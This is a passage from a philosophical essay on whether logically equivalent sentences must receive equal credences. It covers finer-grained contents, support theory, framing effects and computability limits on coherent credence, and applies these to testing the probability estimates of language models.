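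Chalmers, in *Probability and Propositions*, shows how conditionalization creates a problem for the coarser view. In his example, 1 in 10 people with property P have schizophrenia, and so do 9 in 10 people with both P and property Q. Utterson knows that Dr Jekyll has P, so his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia is 0.1, and his credence given that Jekyll has Q is 0.9. He then observes that Mr Hyde has Q. Jekyll is Hyde, but Utterson has no evidence of that. If "Hyde has Q" and "Jekyll has Q" express one proposition, Utterson has learned that Jekyll has Q and should raise his credence to 0.9, which is plainly wrong.

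Chalmers adapts another case from real life. In the 1980s, someone calling herself Wanda Tinasky wrote comic letters to newspapers in Northern California. Many readers suspected the novelist Thomas Pynchon, until an English professor, Don Foster, noticed that the letters strongly resembled the writing of an obscure poet named Tom Hawkins. Suppose Foster began with credence 0.5 in each candidate, and the textual evidence was 99 times as likely if Tinasky was Hawkins as if Tinasky was Pynchon. His credence in Hawkins should rise to 0.99. But if Tinasky really was Hawkins, then on the coarser view "Tinasky is Hawkins" has the same content as "Tinasky is Tinasky". Foster was already certain of that, so no evidence could have raised his credence.

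Defenders of the coarser view can say that Foster has both credences in a single proposition, each under a different *guise*, or way of thinking of it. Chalmers replies that each guise would then have its own probability function, and Bayesian theory has no rule for how information under one guise should change credences under another. Making the guise part of the object of credence solves that problem but gives up the coarser view.

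They can also treat Foster's ignorance as a failure to be ideal, much as standard theory treats ignorance of logic. Chalmers answers that Foster and Utterson could both be perfect reasoners and still be in the same position. An ideal reasoner who knew every true identity would also know whether every statement was true, and would have no use for probabilities. For any statement S, we can introduce "Fred" as a name for its truth value. If S is true, "Fred is the value True" is a true identity, so anyone who knew every true identity would know that S is true.

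These arguments are strong for Orwell and Blair but much weaker for the safe code, because a perfect reasoner who knew the code under one description would also know it under the other.

### Sentences and ways of thinking as objects of credence

The simplest way to get finer objects of belief is to attach credences to sentences. Without rules about how sentences are related, credences may differ within all four example pairs, even the one about the cup and the dog.

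Chalmers regards this as "very much a last resort". Suppose a German speaker, Max, wonders whether two people he has heard of are the same person, and English has only one name for both. No English sentence captures what he is unsure of. Using Max's own sentences helps with his case, but not with that of someone who thinks without words. Chalmers imagines Fred in a hall of mirrors containing three red balls and hundreds of reflections. Without speaking, Fred attends to a ball in one mirror and a ball in another, and has a credence of about one third that they are the same ball.

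Neither difficulty matters much for elicited credences, since a tester always starts by giving the model a sentence. Chalmers's further objection does apply to them. Much Bayesian reasoning relies on relations between sets of possibilities, and bare sentences do not stand in these relations. For example, if B is true in every situation where A is true, the credence in B should be at least as high as the credence in A.

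Chalmers therefore prefers sets that reflect how a person thinks of things. A *centred world* is a possible world with one individual marked as "me" and one time marked as "now". We could give Tom a complete description of a centred world, without names such as "Orwell", and ask him to suppose that it describes his own situation. The *primary intension* of a sentence is the set of centred worlds whose descriptions would make him certain of the sentence, if he could take in the whole description and reason about it ideally.

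Tom might know Orwell as a famous author and Blair as a customer in a café, as Mahtani suggests in *Replies to commentators* (2024). In some centred worlds, one man writes the books and another, who writes nothing, drinks the coffee. Given a description of such a world, Tom would conclude that Orwell is a writer and Blair is not. The two sentences therefore have different primary intensions, and his credences in them may differ. In each of the other three pairs, the sentences have the same primary intension. No description would lead an ideal reasoner to accept that the cup is to the right of the dog while denying that the dog is to the left of the cup, or to accept one sentence about the safe while denying the other.

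Chalmers concedes that primary intensions are too coarse to serve as beliefs, because "3 + 7 = 10" and "All elephants are elephants" have the same one. He instead builds contents from the primary intensions of a sentence's parts, arranged by its logical form. The two sentences about the safe then have different contents. But each content still determines a set of centred worlds, and Chalmers argues that sentences with the same set should have the same credence, provided the centred worlds cover every hypothesis the thinker takes seriously. So a person could have two distinct beliefs about the safe and still be required to hold them equally firmly.

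### Worlds where logic or arithmetic fails

Allowing different credences about the safe requires possibilities in which some truths of arithmetic are false. The logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed adding *impossible worlds*, which look possible to a limited thinker although logic rules them out. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, apply his proposal to credences: the credence in a claim is the total probability of the worlds, possible or impossible, where it is true.

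Suppose a friend has told you that the code is 7,919, and you have no idea which number is the thousandth prime. You might spread your credence like this:

| World | Possible? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The code is 7,919, which is the thousandth prime | Yes | 0.05 |
| The code is 7,919, which is not the thousandth prime | No | 0.85 |
| The code is some other number, which is not the thousandth prime | Yes | 0.10 |

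Adding up the probabilities of the worlds where each sentence is true gives a credence of 0.90 that the code is 7,919 and 0.05 that it is the thousandth prime. Since 7,919 is the thousandth prime, most of the probability is on an impossible world where the code is 7,919 but not the thousandth prime.

How many other pairs may differ in credence depends on how far the worlds can depart from classical logic. Skipper and Bjerring take two labels from the philosophers Francesco Berto and Mark Jago. On the "Australasian" stance, impossible worlds break classical logic but obey some weaker logic. On the "American" stance, for which Skipper and Bjerring cite Daniel Nolan, the worlds need not obey any logic. An American world can contain "Paris is in France and Proust was French" without containing the same sentence with its halves swapped, so credences may differ in all four pairs.

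The Australasian stance separates fewer pairs. The weaker logics usually considered allow the halves of an "and" sentence to be swapped, so the credences about Paris and Proust must match. Logic alone does not connect "left" with "right" or "Orwell" with "Blair", so credences in those pairs may differ without further rules. The safe is a harder case. Some classical proofs are invalid in intuitionistic logic, for example, but the calculation that 7,919 is the thousandth prime is still valid. The thousandth prime would therefore be 7,919 in any world that obeyed that logic and the basic axioms of arithmetic.

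Skipper and Bjerring reject both stances. The Australasian stance requires a thinker to be omniscient in the weaker logic, which is hardly more realistic than omniscience in classical logic. People fail to see consequences because they have limited resources for reasoning, not because they reason by a different logic. The American stance leaves out even the ordinary ability to draw simple inferences. A compromise that requires worlds to respect only obvious steps still demands too much, because a chain of such steps can reach consequences that are not obvious.

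### Belief that depends on subject matter

Another way to divide beliefs is by what they are about. The approach develops Stephen Yablo's work on subject matter, and Peter Hawke, Aybüke Özgün and Francesco Berto have turned it into formal theories of belief and knowledge. In these theories, a sentence's content consists of the set of worlds where it is true and its *topic*, so equivalent sentences have different contents if their topics differ.

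In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. King William III of England could consider whether England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. Let p be "England can avoid war with France" and q be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". Since "q or not-q" is true in every world, p is equivalent to "p and (q or not-q)". William could think about p but not about the longer sentence.

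In their formal version, each basic sentence has a topic, and the topic of a compound sentence is the fusion of the topics of its parts. Words such as "not" and "and" add nothing to the topic, and the order of fusion makes no difference. Let t(s) be the topic of s, and let K be the fusion of all the topics that a thinker grasps. The thinker is then ignorant whether s is true if either of these conditions holds:

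- t(s) is not part of K.
- Among the worlds compatible with the thinker's information, s is true in some and false in others.

On this theory, the two sentences about Paris and Proust have the same parts and therefore the same topic, so nobody can believe one without believing the other. The formalism leaves open which topics basic sentences have, but it would be odd to deny that the cup and dog sentences are both about the position of a cup and a dog. In the safe example, only one sentence is about prime numbers, so the contents differ.

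That difference does not account for most people who are unsure about the safe. The second condition depends only on the worlds where the sentence is true, so the account treats equivalent sentences alike when a thinker grasps both topics. It allows that a child who has never heard of primes can know that the code is 7,919 without knowing whether it is the thousandth prime, but it does not allow this for an adult who knows what primes are and has not done the calculation, at least if the worlds all obey arithmetic. The account has a similar problem with Tom, who can think about both Orwell and Blair.

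One could extend the theory to credences by assigning a number only where the thinker grasps the topic. Formulation invariance would then hold among sentences that have a credence. Since large language models are trained on text about almost every subject, a topic-based theory justifies few of their violations of formulation invariance, unless one can show that training on text about a topic is not enough to grasp it.

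### List's model and its costs

The philosopher Christian List responded to Mahtani's book with a proposal that keeps the probability axioms and changes only the space they apply to. As Mahtani summarises it, List starts with a set of sentences, each of which has a negation, and a notion of *tenability*. A set of sentences can count as tenable if the thinker cannot, or cannot yet, establish that its members are inconsistent. The worlds are the largest tenable sets. For every sentence, each world contains either the sentence or its negation, but not both. A proposition is a set of these worlds, and credences are ordinary probabilities of propositions.

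For Tom, all four combinations of the sentences about Orwell and Blair are tenable. Suppose he gives them these probabilities:

| | Blair is a writer | Blair is not a writer |
|---|---|---|
| Orwell is a writer | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Orwell is not a writer | 0 | 0.1 |

His credence is 0.9 that Orwell is a writer and 0.2 that Blair is, and he satisfies every axiom. If he learns that they are the same man, he updates as he would on any other evidence, by ruling out the combinations in which only one of the sentences is true. The remaining combinations, both true and both false, have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, so conditionalization gives him a credence of 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, in each sentence.

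Mahtani welcomes the framework but asks three questions about it, one of which is technical and quite serious. List requires that every tenable set be extendable to a complete one, with a verdict on every sentence. Suppose a thinker finds it tenable that the axioms of arithmetic are true and some complicated theorem is false. A complete set would also contain a verdict on every line of the theorem's proof, and at least one of those verdicts would have to be a mistake that the thinker could spot. There may therefore be no complete tenable set that extends the original one, in which case the model cannot represent the thinker's doubt about the theorem, as it should. This problem does not arise for the sentences about Orwell and Blair, because no proof connects them.

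Another question is how to translate between List's abstract sentences and English sentences, whose content can vary with context. Until someone settles that, the model does not determine which claims about a person's credences are true. Mahtani also asks what rationality would still require if a thinker could decide on a whim which sets are tenable.

Here are the verdicts of the different accounts on whether a rational thinker's credences may differ:

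| Account | Cup and dog | Paris and Proust | Safe code | Orwell and Blair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of possible situations | No | No | No | No |
| Sentences without added rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Primary intensions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Impossible worlds with a weaker logic | Yes, without rules for "left" and "right" | No | Only if arithmetic can fail there | Yes |
| Impossible worlds without any logic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
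| Topics | No | No | Only for someone who does not grasp the topic of primes | No |
| List's tenable sets, for a competent speaker | No | No | Yes, if the sets can be completed | Yes |

List's model comes closest to the common intuition that the first two pairs should match and the others need not. But it does so because we stipulated what a competent speaker finds untenable, which the probability calculus does not determine.

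### Support theory: judged probability depends on the description

None of these accounts predicts how far real judgments will vary with wording. *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, presents a theory that does. The theory describes how people judge probabilities, not how they should. It assigns probabilities to hypotheses, which are descriptions of events, so one event can have several probabilities.

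Each hypothesis A has a *support* s(A), a non-negative number for the strength of the evidence that comes to the judge's mind in its favour. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose A is "death due to an accident" and someone unpacks it into "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident". The event is the same, but the longer description generally has more support, so its judged probability is higher. Naming cases reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes others more prominent. By the same formula, unpacking B lowers the judged probability of A.

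In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. They described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. In the short list, "none of the above" received an average of 50 per cent. In the long list, the three added diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above" together received 69 per cent, although they covered the same possibilities. The probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31 to 16 per cent. The odds of all other diagnoses against gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy combined rose from 1:1 to about 2.2:1. By the formula, if support for those two diagnoses stayed the same, unpacking more than doubled the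 support for the rest.

In later experiments, however, naming cases with little support lowered the judged probability. Students thought "death from a natural cause" was more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause".

In support theory, the probability of A rather than B and the probability of B rather than A always add up to 1, whatever the supports are. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked some medical students for the probability that a heart attack patient would survive a stay in hospital, and others for the probability that the patient would die, the averages were 78 and 21 per cent, which add up to almost 100. Yet when they split the patient's future into four periods of survival and asked different doctors about each, the averages added up to 164 per cent. A judge whose probabilities depend heavily on wording can therefore still pass a test that compares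 a claim with its exact opposite. A language model could in principle do the same, so checks on negations need to be accompanied by checks that divide one claim into several.

The wording of a description can affect what people decide as well as the numbers they report. Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students whether they would order a CT scan for a woman with fever and headache. Of those who read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", 20 per cent said they would. When the sentence also listed four other conditions, 32 per cent did. An effect on decisions does not make it reasonable to treat the two wordings differently.

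### When the wording is evidence

Sometimes it is reasonable to respond differently to logically equivalent sentences, because a listener can learn something from which one the speaker chose. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions *information equivalent* if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. Logically equivalent descriptions are often not information equivalent.

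Suppose a glass now contains half its volume of water, and you think it equally likely that it was full or empty earlier. Suppose also that speakers call such a glass "half empty" 70 per cent of the time if it used to be full, and 30 per cent of the time if it used to be empty. On hearing "half empty", you should raise your credence that it used to be full to

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7.

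A listener who hears "half full" should lower it to 0.3. The numbers are invented, but listeners do make this inference. *Focus, Polarity and Framing Effects* (2009) cites Sher and McKenzie's finding that people can infer a glass's earlier level from how someone describes it now.

Sher and McKenzie explain in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that "the glass is half full" and "the glass is half empty" support exactly the same conclusions. But "the speaker said that the glass is half full" and "the speaker said that it is half empty" are different facts, and an experimenter can tell people about the glass only by choosing a description. So a thinker who assigns credences only to sets of possible situations may still answer differently depending on the description, because the speaker's choice of words is also evidence.

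There is evidence that such inferences help to produce framing effects. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 American adults a report that girls and boys do equally well at mathematics. Some read that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and others read the reverse. When asked which group was naturally more skilled, participants who scored higher on a separate test of inferring what a speaker implies were more likely to choose the standard group, though the relationship was modest. Even a correct inference about what a writer believes isn't necessarily a good reason to believe it oneself, especially when the report says that the groups performed equally.

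It is debatable whether this kind of information is part of what the words mean or something the speaker implies. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, uses framing effects to explore that boundary. If "75% lean" partly means that the beef is leaner than usual, then it is not equivalent to "25% fat", and formulation invariance does not apply to the pair.

The same distinction applies to elicited credences. In a language model's training data, the particular words of a question may go with one answer more often than another. The model's two numbers could then be credences conditional on different evidence, like those of the perfect predictor trained on Ada's and Ben's writing. Anyone defending 0.8 and 0.4 for the cup and the dog in this way would need to explain why a tester's choice of "right" over "left" is evidence of where the cup is. The choice would not be evidence if the tester made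 it by tossing a coin.

Psychologists have used that control on people. Redelmeier and colleagues considered whether doctors might take a question about a particular outcome as a hint that the outcome was likely. They answered that the effect was large even though the doctors knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. They added that it had also appeared in non-medical experiments where participants knew the hypothesis had been chosen at random. One could tell a language model that the hypothesis was chosen at random too. If its answers still differed, the difference would be hard to explain as a reasonable response to evidence, as long as the model showed elsewhere that it understood the instruction.

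### Whether finer contents excuse every inconsistency

If we can distinguish beliefs as finely as we like, we can always save a thinker from incoherence by saying that two sentences had different contents for that thinker. With unrestricted impossible worlds, no set of credences is incoherent. To show this, we can assign each sentence in any list a random number between 0 and 1, and let the worlds be all possible selections of sentences from the list, including contradictory ones. We then set the probability of each selection by including each sentence independently, with its number as the chance of inclusion. Every sentence then has the credence we assigned it. If everything else were tenable, List's worlds would add only the requirement that the credences in a sentence and its negation sum to 1.

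Pettigrew developed Ian Hacking's idea of what a person has not ruled out, and Hacking had anticipated the complaint. He answered that a thinker can still be at fault for accepting bets that guarantee a loss, provided that the bookmaker is no better informed than the thinker. Skipper and Bjerring side with the philosopher Ellery Eells, who objected that such a bookmaker would miss the same inconsistencies as the thinker. Anyone unaware of an inconsistency would then count as rational, however obvious it was. Skipper and Bjerring conclude that a theory has to represent which inferences a thinker can make with limited resources, as theories of step-limited reasoning try to do.

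Chalmers's account escapes the objection more easily, because ideal reasoning, rather than the thinker, determines which sentences share a primary intension. A thinker who doesn't know who Blair is can be excused for a mismatch, but one who is careless with "left" and "right" or fails to calculate cannot. The account therefore treats everyone who hasn't worked out the thousandth prime as falling short of the ideal. That is a serious drawback for someone who wants a norm that real thinkers can meet, but it seems more tolerable for someone who only wants to know how far a model's credences are from ideal ones.

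Defenders of any of these accounts can reply by requiring independent evidence of how a thinker divides up possibilities. Besides Tom's two credences, we have other reasons to think that he distinguishes Orwell from Blair. He would be surprised to learn that they are the same man, and he could say which of them he had seen in the café. Without such evidence, saying that a thinker's two credences have different contents only redescribes the mismatch between them.

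Accounts with finer contents also predict how learning changes credences. When Tom learns that Orwell is Blair, his credences of 0.9 and 0.2 should both become 0.67. Someone who learns that 7,919 is the thousandth prime should become equally confident in both sentences about the safe. A researcher could test a language model by adding the missing fact to the prompt for both sentences and checking whether the elicited credences converge. If they do, a plausible explanation of the original difference is that the model didn't know the fact, or at least didn't use it. If they still differ, ignorance of the equivalence is a poor explanation, and the researcher should suspect the method or the model's reasoning. In the cup and dog examples, the only fact to add is what the words mean.

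## Why full invariance is out of reach for a bounded reasoner

Someone who knows the code of the safe and what a prime number is needs only calculation to work out whether the code is the thousandth prime. A *bounded reasoner*, one with limited time, memory or computing steps, will always leave some calculations undone. It seems to follow that no bounded reasoner can give all equivalent sentences the same credence.

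A bounded reasoner can achieve full invariance on its own, since a one-line program that returns 0.5 for every sentence is fully invariant. The difficulty is combining invariance with other things we want from credences, such as certainty that 0 = 0 and uncertainty about whether it will rain. How hard this is depends on what we add and on which sentences the credences have to cover.

### Obvious steps add up

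A modest norm would require equal credences across obvious steps and excuse everything harder. Elga and Rayo show that we cannot hold a single credence function to that norm alone. In their terminology, a credence function q *respects* an entailment from A to B if q(A) ≤ q(B). For example, anyone who understands "and" should be at least as confident that it is sunny as that it is sunny and windy. Now take a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, each of which obviously entails the next. If q respects every link, then

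q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ).

So q also respects the entailment from the first sentence to the last, however hard that entailment is to see. Equivalent sentences entail each other, so if every step in a chain is an obvious equivalence, q must assign equal credences to the first and last sentences.

Elga and Rayo also have an example that shows how much this demands. One of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

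((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The sentence is a contradiction, as a few obvious steps reveal:

1. "(S and not-W) or S" is true exactly when S is, so replace it with S.
2. "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is, so replace it with W.
3. Regroup what remains as "(S and W) and not-(W and S)".
4. Swap the last two letters to get "(S and W) and not-(S and W)".

A credence function that assigns the same value across each step must assign 0 to Moriarty's sentence from the start. Watson would accept every step if he thought about it, but at first glance he might give the sentence 0.2, which makes the bet look worth £20. It would be harsh to call him incompetent for that. Elga and Rayo conclude that a norm on a single credence function cannot require respect for every obvious entailment without also requiring respect for some that are not obvious. A sharper definition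 of "obvious" would not avoid this problem, because the argument works for any definition on which obvious steps can add up to a long proof. Elga and Rayo respond by representing a thinker with several credence functions.

This argument shows that a seemingly modest norm is very demanding. It does not depend on computing power, and it leaves open whether anyone can meet the norm.

Testers have to allow some margin for error, and the allowed differences can add up along a chain of sentences. Suppose they accept a difference of up to 0.02 at each step. A model could give a credence of 0.80 to the first sentence in a 30-step chain, 0.78 to the next, and so on down to 0.20. All 30 comparisons would pass, although the first and last credences differ by 0.6. In general, a tolerance of ε per step guarantees only that credences n steps apart differ by at most nε.

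The small gaps also take many samples to detect. If a tester estimates credences near one half from shares of sampled answers, reducing the standard error of a difference to 0.01 takes about 5,000 samples of each sentence. A hundred samples of each are enough to detect the gap of 0.6. A tester who already knows that two distant sentences are equivalent should therefore compare them directly.

Tolerance also offers a way around the chain argument. If competence requires only that credences differ by at most 0.02 at each obvious step, a credence function can be competent at every step and still give very different credences to sentences separated by a long proof. At 50 steps or more, the norm does not limit the difference at all, since two credences cannot differ by more than 1. But the limit is still tight for short proofs. Moriarty's sentence is four steps from an open contradiction, so Watson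 could give it at most 0.08. A tolerance of 0.05 would allow his 0.2, but it would also allow someone to be five percentage points more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

### Propositional logic and a loophole

Propositional logic deals with formulas built from basic sentences with "and", "or" and "not". A *tautology* is a formula that is true whatever the truth values of its basic sentences. A truth table can test for this, but it needs 2ⁿ rows for a formula with n basic sentences. That is about a million rows when n is 20 and more than 10³⁰ when n is 100.

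One row of its truth table in which a formula is false is enough to show that it is not a tautology. The class *coNP* contains the problems for which short evidence can confirm the answer "no" in this way. Testing for tautologies is *coNP-complete*, which means that it belongs to this class and a fast program can translate every other problem in the class into it. An algorithm that always recognised tautologies in *polynomial time*, where the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length, would therefore solve all these problems in polynomial time. It would also prove that P = NP, roughly that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different.

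Suppose that a credence function has three properties:

- It gives equivalent formulas the same credence.
- It gives every tautology a credence of 1.
- It gives every other formula a credence below 1.

We could then test whether a formula is a tautology by computing its credence and checking whether it is 1. So computing the credences is at least as hard as recognising tautologies, and if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every formula. Arguments of this kind are common in the study of reasoning. *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework* (2026), for example, proves that a problem about inferring explanations from uncertain evidence is hard by translating tautology testing into it.

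Without the requirement that other formulas get less than 1, full coherence becomes cheap. A reasoner can store k truth assignments and let its credence in a formula be the share of them in which the formula is true. Here is an example with k = 4:

| Stored assignment | Sunny | Windy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False |
| 2 | True | False | False |
| 3 | False | True | True |
| 4 | False | False | False |

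This reasoner has a credence of 0.5 that it is sunny, 0.5 that it is windy, 0.25 that it is both and 0.75 that it is at least one, as the axioms require. Equivalent formulas are true in the same assignments, so they get the same credence, and every tautology gets 1. Moriarty's sentence is false in all four assignments, so the reasoner turns down the bet without working through a chain of inferences. With 1,000 assignments and a formula 10,000 symbols long, the check takes about ten million simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second.

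The drawback is that the reasoner is certain of some claims that are not logical truths. None of its assignments makes the day both sunny and rainy, so it is certain that the two never occur together. If it then sees rain falling in sunshine, it cannot update its credences by conditionalization, because the rule would require dividing by zero.

If the assignments are chosen at random, the reasoner's unjustified certainties would mostly concern claims with rare exceptions. With 1,000 assignments, a formula that is false in 1 per cent of all rows has only about one chance in 23,000 of being true in every stored assignment, but one that is false in one row in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance.

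The reasoner also has to use the same assignments for every question. If it drew new ones each time, equivalent formulas would get different credences by chance, just as they do when a tester samples a language model's answers. The assignments also have to fit what the reasoner has learned. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even one assignment that satisfies a long list of arbitrary conditions. Storing assignments may therefore only move the hard computation from answering questions to deciding what to store.

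In propositional logic, then, a bounded reasoner can achieve full invariance. But if P ≠ NP, it cannot also assign a credence strictly between 0 and 1 to every sentence that logic neither proves nor refutes.

### Arithmetic, where the loophole closes

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. A sentence is *provable* if it follows from the axioms and *refutable* if its negation does. Some sentences are neither, and we assume that none is both.

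Suppose a program E takes any sentence of arithmetic and eventually returns a credence. Suppose also that E gives provably equivalent sentences the same credence, with 1 for "0 = 0" and 0 for "0 = 1". Then E gives every provable sentence a credence of 1, because it is provably equivalent to "0 = 0", and every refutable sentence a credence of 0, because it is provably equivalent to "0 = 1". E can give the remaining sentences any credences.

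No such program can exist. The following argument adapts a proof in the free logic textbook of the Open Logic Project:

1. Number all the formulas that have a blank for a number, such as "__ is even". For each n, filling the blank in formula n with the number n itself produces a sentence.
2. Write a program P that takes a number n, runs E on that sentence, and answers "yes" if the credence is 0.5 or less and "no" if it is higher.
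3. For any program that always answers "yes" or "no", arithmetic has a matching formula. Filling its blank with a number produces a provable sentence if the program answers "yes" to that number, and a refutable one if it answers "no". Let k be the number of the formula that matches P.
4. Run P on k. If it answers "yes", the sentence made from formula k and the number k is provable. E then gives that sentence 1, so P should have answered "no". If P answers "no", the sentence is refutable, E gives it 0, and P should have answered "yes".

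Either answer leads to a contradiction, so E does not exist. The textbook proves the result for Q, a much weaker theory with eight axioms, and it carries over because Peano arithmetic proves everything that Q proves.

Logicians call the provable and refutable sentences *computably inseparable*, meaning that no algorithm can sort all sentences into two groups with every provable one in one group and every refutable one in the other. *Pour-El's Landscape* (2023) traces the result for weak arithmetic to work Raymond Smullyan published in 1958. *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (Cheng, 2022) describes a stronger property that Peano arithmetic also has. Given any two programs that generate lists with no sentence in common, one containing every provable sentence and the other every refutable one, an algorithm can produce a sentence that is on neither list.

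Allowing approximate agreement does not help, because the argument needs only that E gives provable sentences more than 0.5 and refutable ones no more than 0.5. Suppose equivalent sentences may differ by up to 0.1, and E gives "0 = 0" at least 0.9 and "0 = 1" at most 0.1. Then every provable sentence gets at least 0.8 and every refutable one at most 0.2, which is still impossible. A tolerance of 0.02 *per step* avoids this result only because it lets credences drift arbitrarily far over a long enough proof.

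Storing worlds does not help either. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1964 result by the logician Haim Gaifman that every coherent credence function amounts to a weighted mixture of worlds. A world for arithmetic must label every sentence true or false, and the labels must be consistent with each other and with the axioms. The Open Logic Project's textbook proves that no algorithm can compute even one such labeling, so a program has no suitable world to store.

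A bounded reasoner could instead store a simple structure, such as a 12-hour clock on which 7 + 8 = 3. It could then check any sentence about the clock by going through the 12 numbers, and it would give equal credences to any two sentences that are equivalent by logic alone. But 0 comes straight after 11 on the clock, whereas the axioms of arithmetic say that 0 does not come after any number. So this method works for equivalence in pure logic, but not for equivalence given the axioms of arithmetic. It also matters that the sentences can involve multiplication, because an algorithm can decide every sentence about addition alone, although the textbook notes that the method is too slow to be feasible.

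*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) applies the same considerations to logical omniscience and concludes that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute a logically omniscient probability function for arithmetic. A program can compute credences that don't reflect how sentences follow from one another, but there is little point in attaching such credences to sentences of a logical language.

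These results concern programs that accept sentences of any length, so they do not apply directly to a typical language model, which has a maximum input length and accepts only finitely many sentences. A large enough table could hold coherent credences for all of those sentences. The obstacle is then the size of the table, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of just 20 tokens. The impossibility proof does apply to a system that accepts sentences of any length, such as a model with an external memory that can always grow.

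The proof also gives no reason to expect failure on ordinary tests, because the sentence that defeats E has to encode the whole of E, which for a language model would include billions of weights. Computability theory therefore doesn't explain why a model gives different credences to the sentences about the cup and the dog. Dragonevskiy avoids the problem by defining coherence for a finite set of sentences whose logical relations and paraphrases are already known. A model's credences must then fit some probability function, and each claim must have the same credence in every context, a condition known as the *law of one price*. This norm can be tested, but only because someone other than the model has already worked out the relations and paraphrases.

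### From "cannot" to "need not"

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If no bounded reasoner can be fully coherent, it seems to follow that none has a duty to be. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild defends this kind of inference for limits that apply to every computer. Real agents have less computing power than a Turing machine, so a requirement that no Turing machine can satisfy cannot be a norm for them. Lopez-Wild notes that this only removes the duty to meet the requirement and does not imply that agents ought to violate it. At most, then, a model is excused for giving equivalent sentences different credences.

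Lopez-Wild applies the principle to a dispute about probabilities over infinite sets, but still assumes that bounded agents should have coherent credences. The agents in that theory assign credences to sets of outcomes, presented in a purpose-built code, and never have to work out which set a sentence expresses. When credences attach to sentences of arithmetic, coherence is impossible to compute, so by Lopez-Wild's own principle, coherence would not be a norm for such credences either.

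Other philosophers start from the more ordinary limits of human minds. Elga and Rayo list Gilbert Harman and Christopher Cherniak among those who want norms that require less than full coherence. Harman pointed out that someone who drew every consequence of their beliefs would fill their mind with trivialities. Cherniak's argument, as Elga and Rayo report it, is that finding relevant memories quickly is a hard computational problem, so a thinker needs a small short-term store that they can search fast but not exhaustively. Different information will then be available in different circumstances, so some failures to notice an equivalence may be an unavoidable side effect of a sensibly organised mind.

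Defenders of ideal norms can accept all this and deny that it matters, because they use the norms to evaluate beliefs, not to tell people what to do. David Christensen and Declan Smithies both defend such ideals. Smithies distinguishes ordinary standards of rationality, which do not require logical omniscience, from ideal standards, which do. Similarly, no weather forecaster can achieve a Brier penalty of zero every day, but zero is still the right point to measure forecasts from. Credences of 0.90 and 0.05 in the two sentences about the safe are further from coherence than credences of 0.90 and 0.85, whatever the thinker could have calculated.

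Jennifer Carr, whose defence of ideal norms Lopez-Wild discusses, argues that adjusting norms to human limits is arbitrary. People who do this usually excuse a slow or forgetful thinker but not one who relies on unreliable heuristics or delusional reasoning. These are all limitations, and Carr thinks only convention determines which of them lower the standard. David Thorstad replies that the standard depends on permanent features of a mind, such as the capacity of its working memory, and not on temporary states, such as which beliefs are in working memory at the moment.

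Thorstad's distinction is hard to apply to a language model. The number of layers and the maximum input length are clearly permanent features. But a model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so a learned tendency to give lower credences to sentences containing "left" might also count as permanent, even though further training could remove it. Applying the distinction would then mean excusing the kind of mismatch that seems least excusable.

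Lopez-Wild complains that ideal norms make no interesting distinction between a careful planner and someone who makes life decisions with tea leaves and horoscopes, since both are irrational. But incoherence comes in degrees, and one can measure it by the size of a guaranteed loss or by the distance to the nearest coherent credences, so ideal norms can still distinguish the two. Lopez-Wild's second complaint, that ideal norms give no guidance on how to improve, is harder to answer. Someone who knows that 0.90 and 0.05 are incoherent still does not know which credence to change, or whether the calculation is worth the time. Ideal norms may even encourage bad solutions. A developer who rewarded a model only for agreement between equivalent sentences would reward it just as much for answering 0.5 to everything, or for being certain of whatever holds in a few stored worlds.

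A reasoner that cannot match every equivalent pair may still easily match a particular one, such as the pair about the cup and the dog, and its general inability does not excuse a failure there. But requiring it to match every obvious pair at once would bring back full invariance, by the chain argument. A norm for bounded reasoners therefore has to specify when each pair counts, for instance when the reasoner is considering both sentences.

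"Ought implies can" is relevant only if we are judging the model. Someone who uses a model's credences to make decisions needs them to be right, even if the model could not have done better.

### What longer reasoning changes

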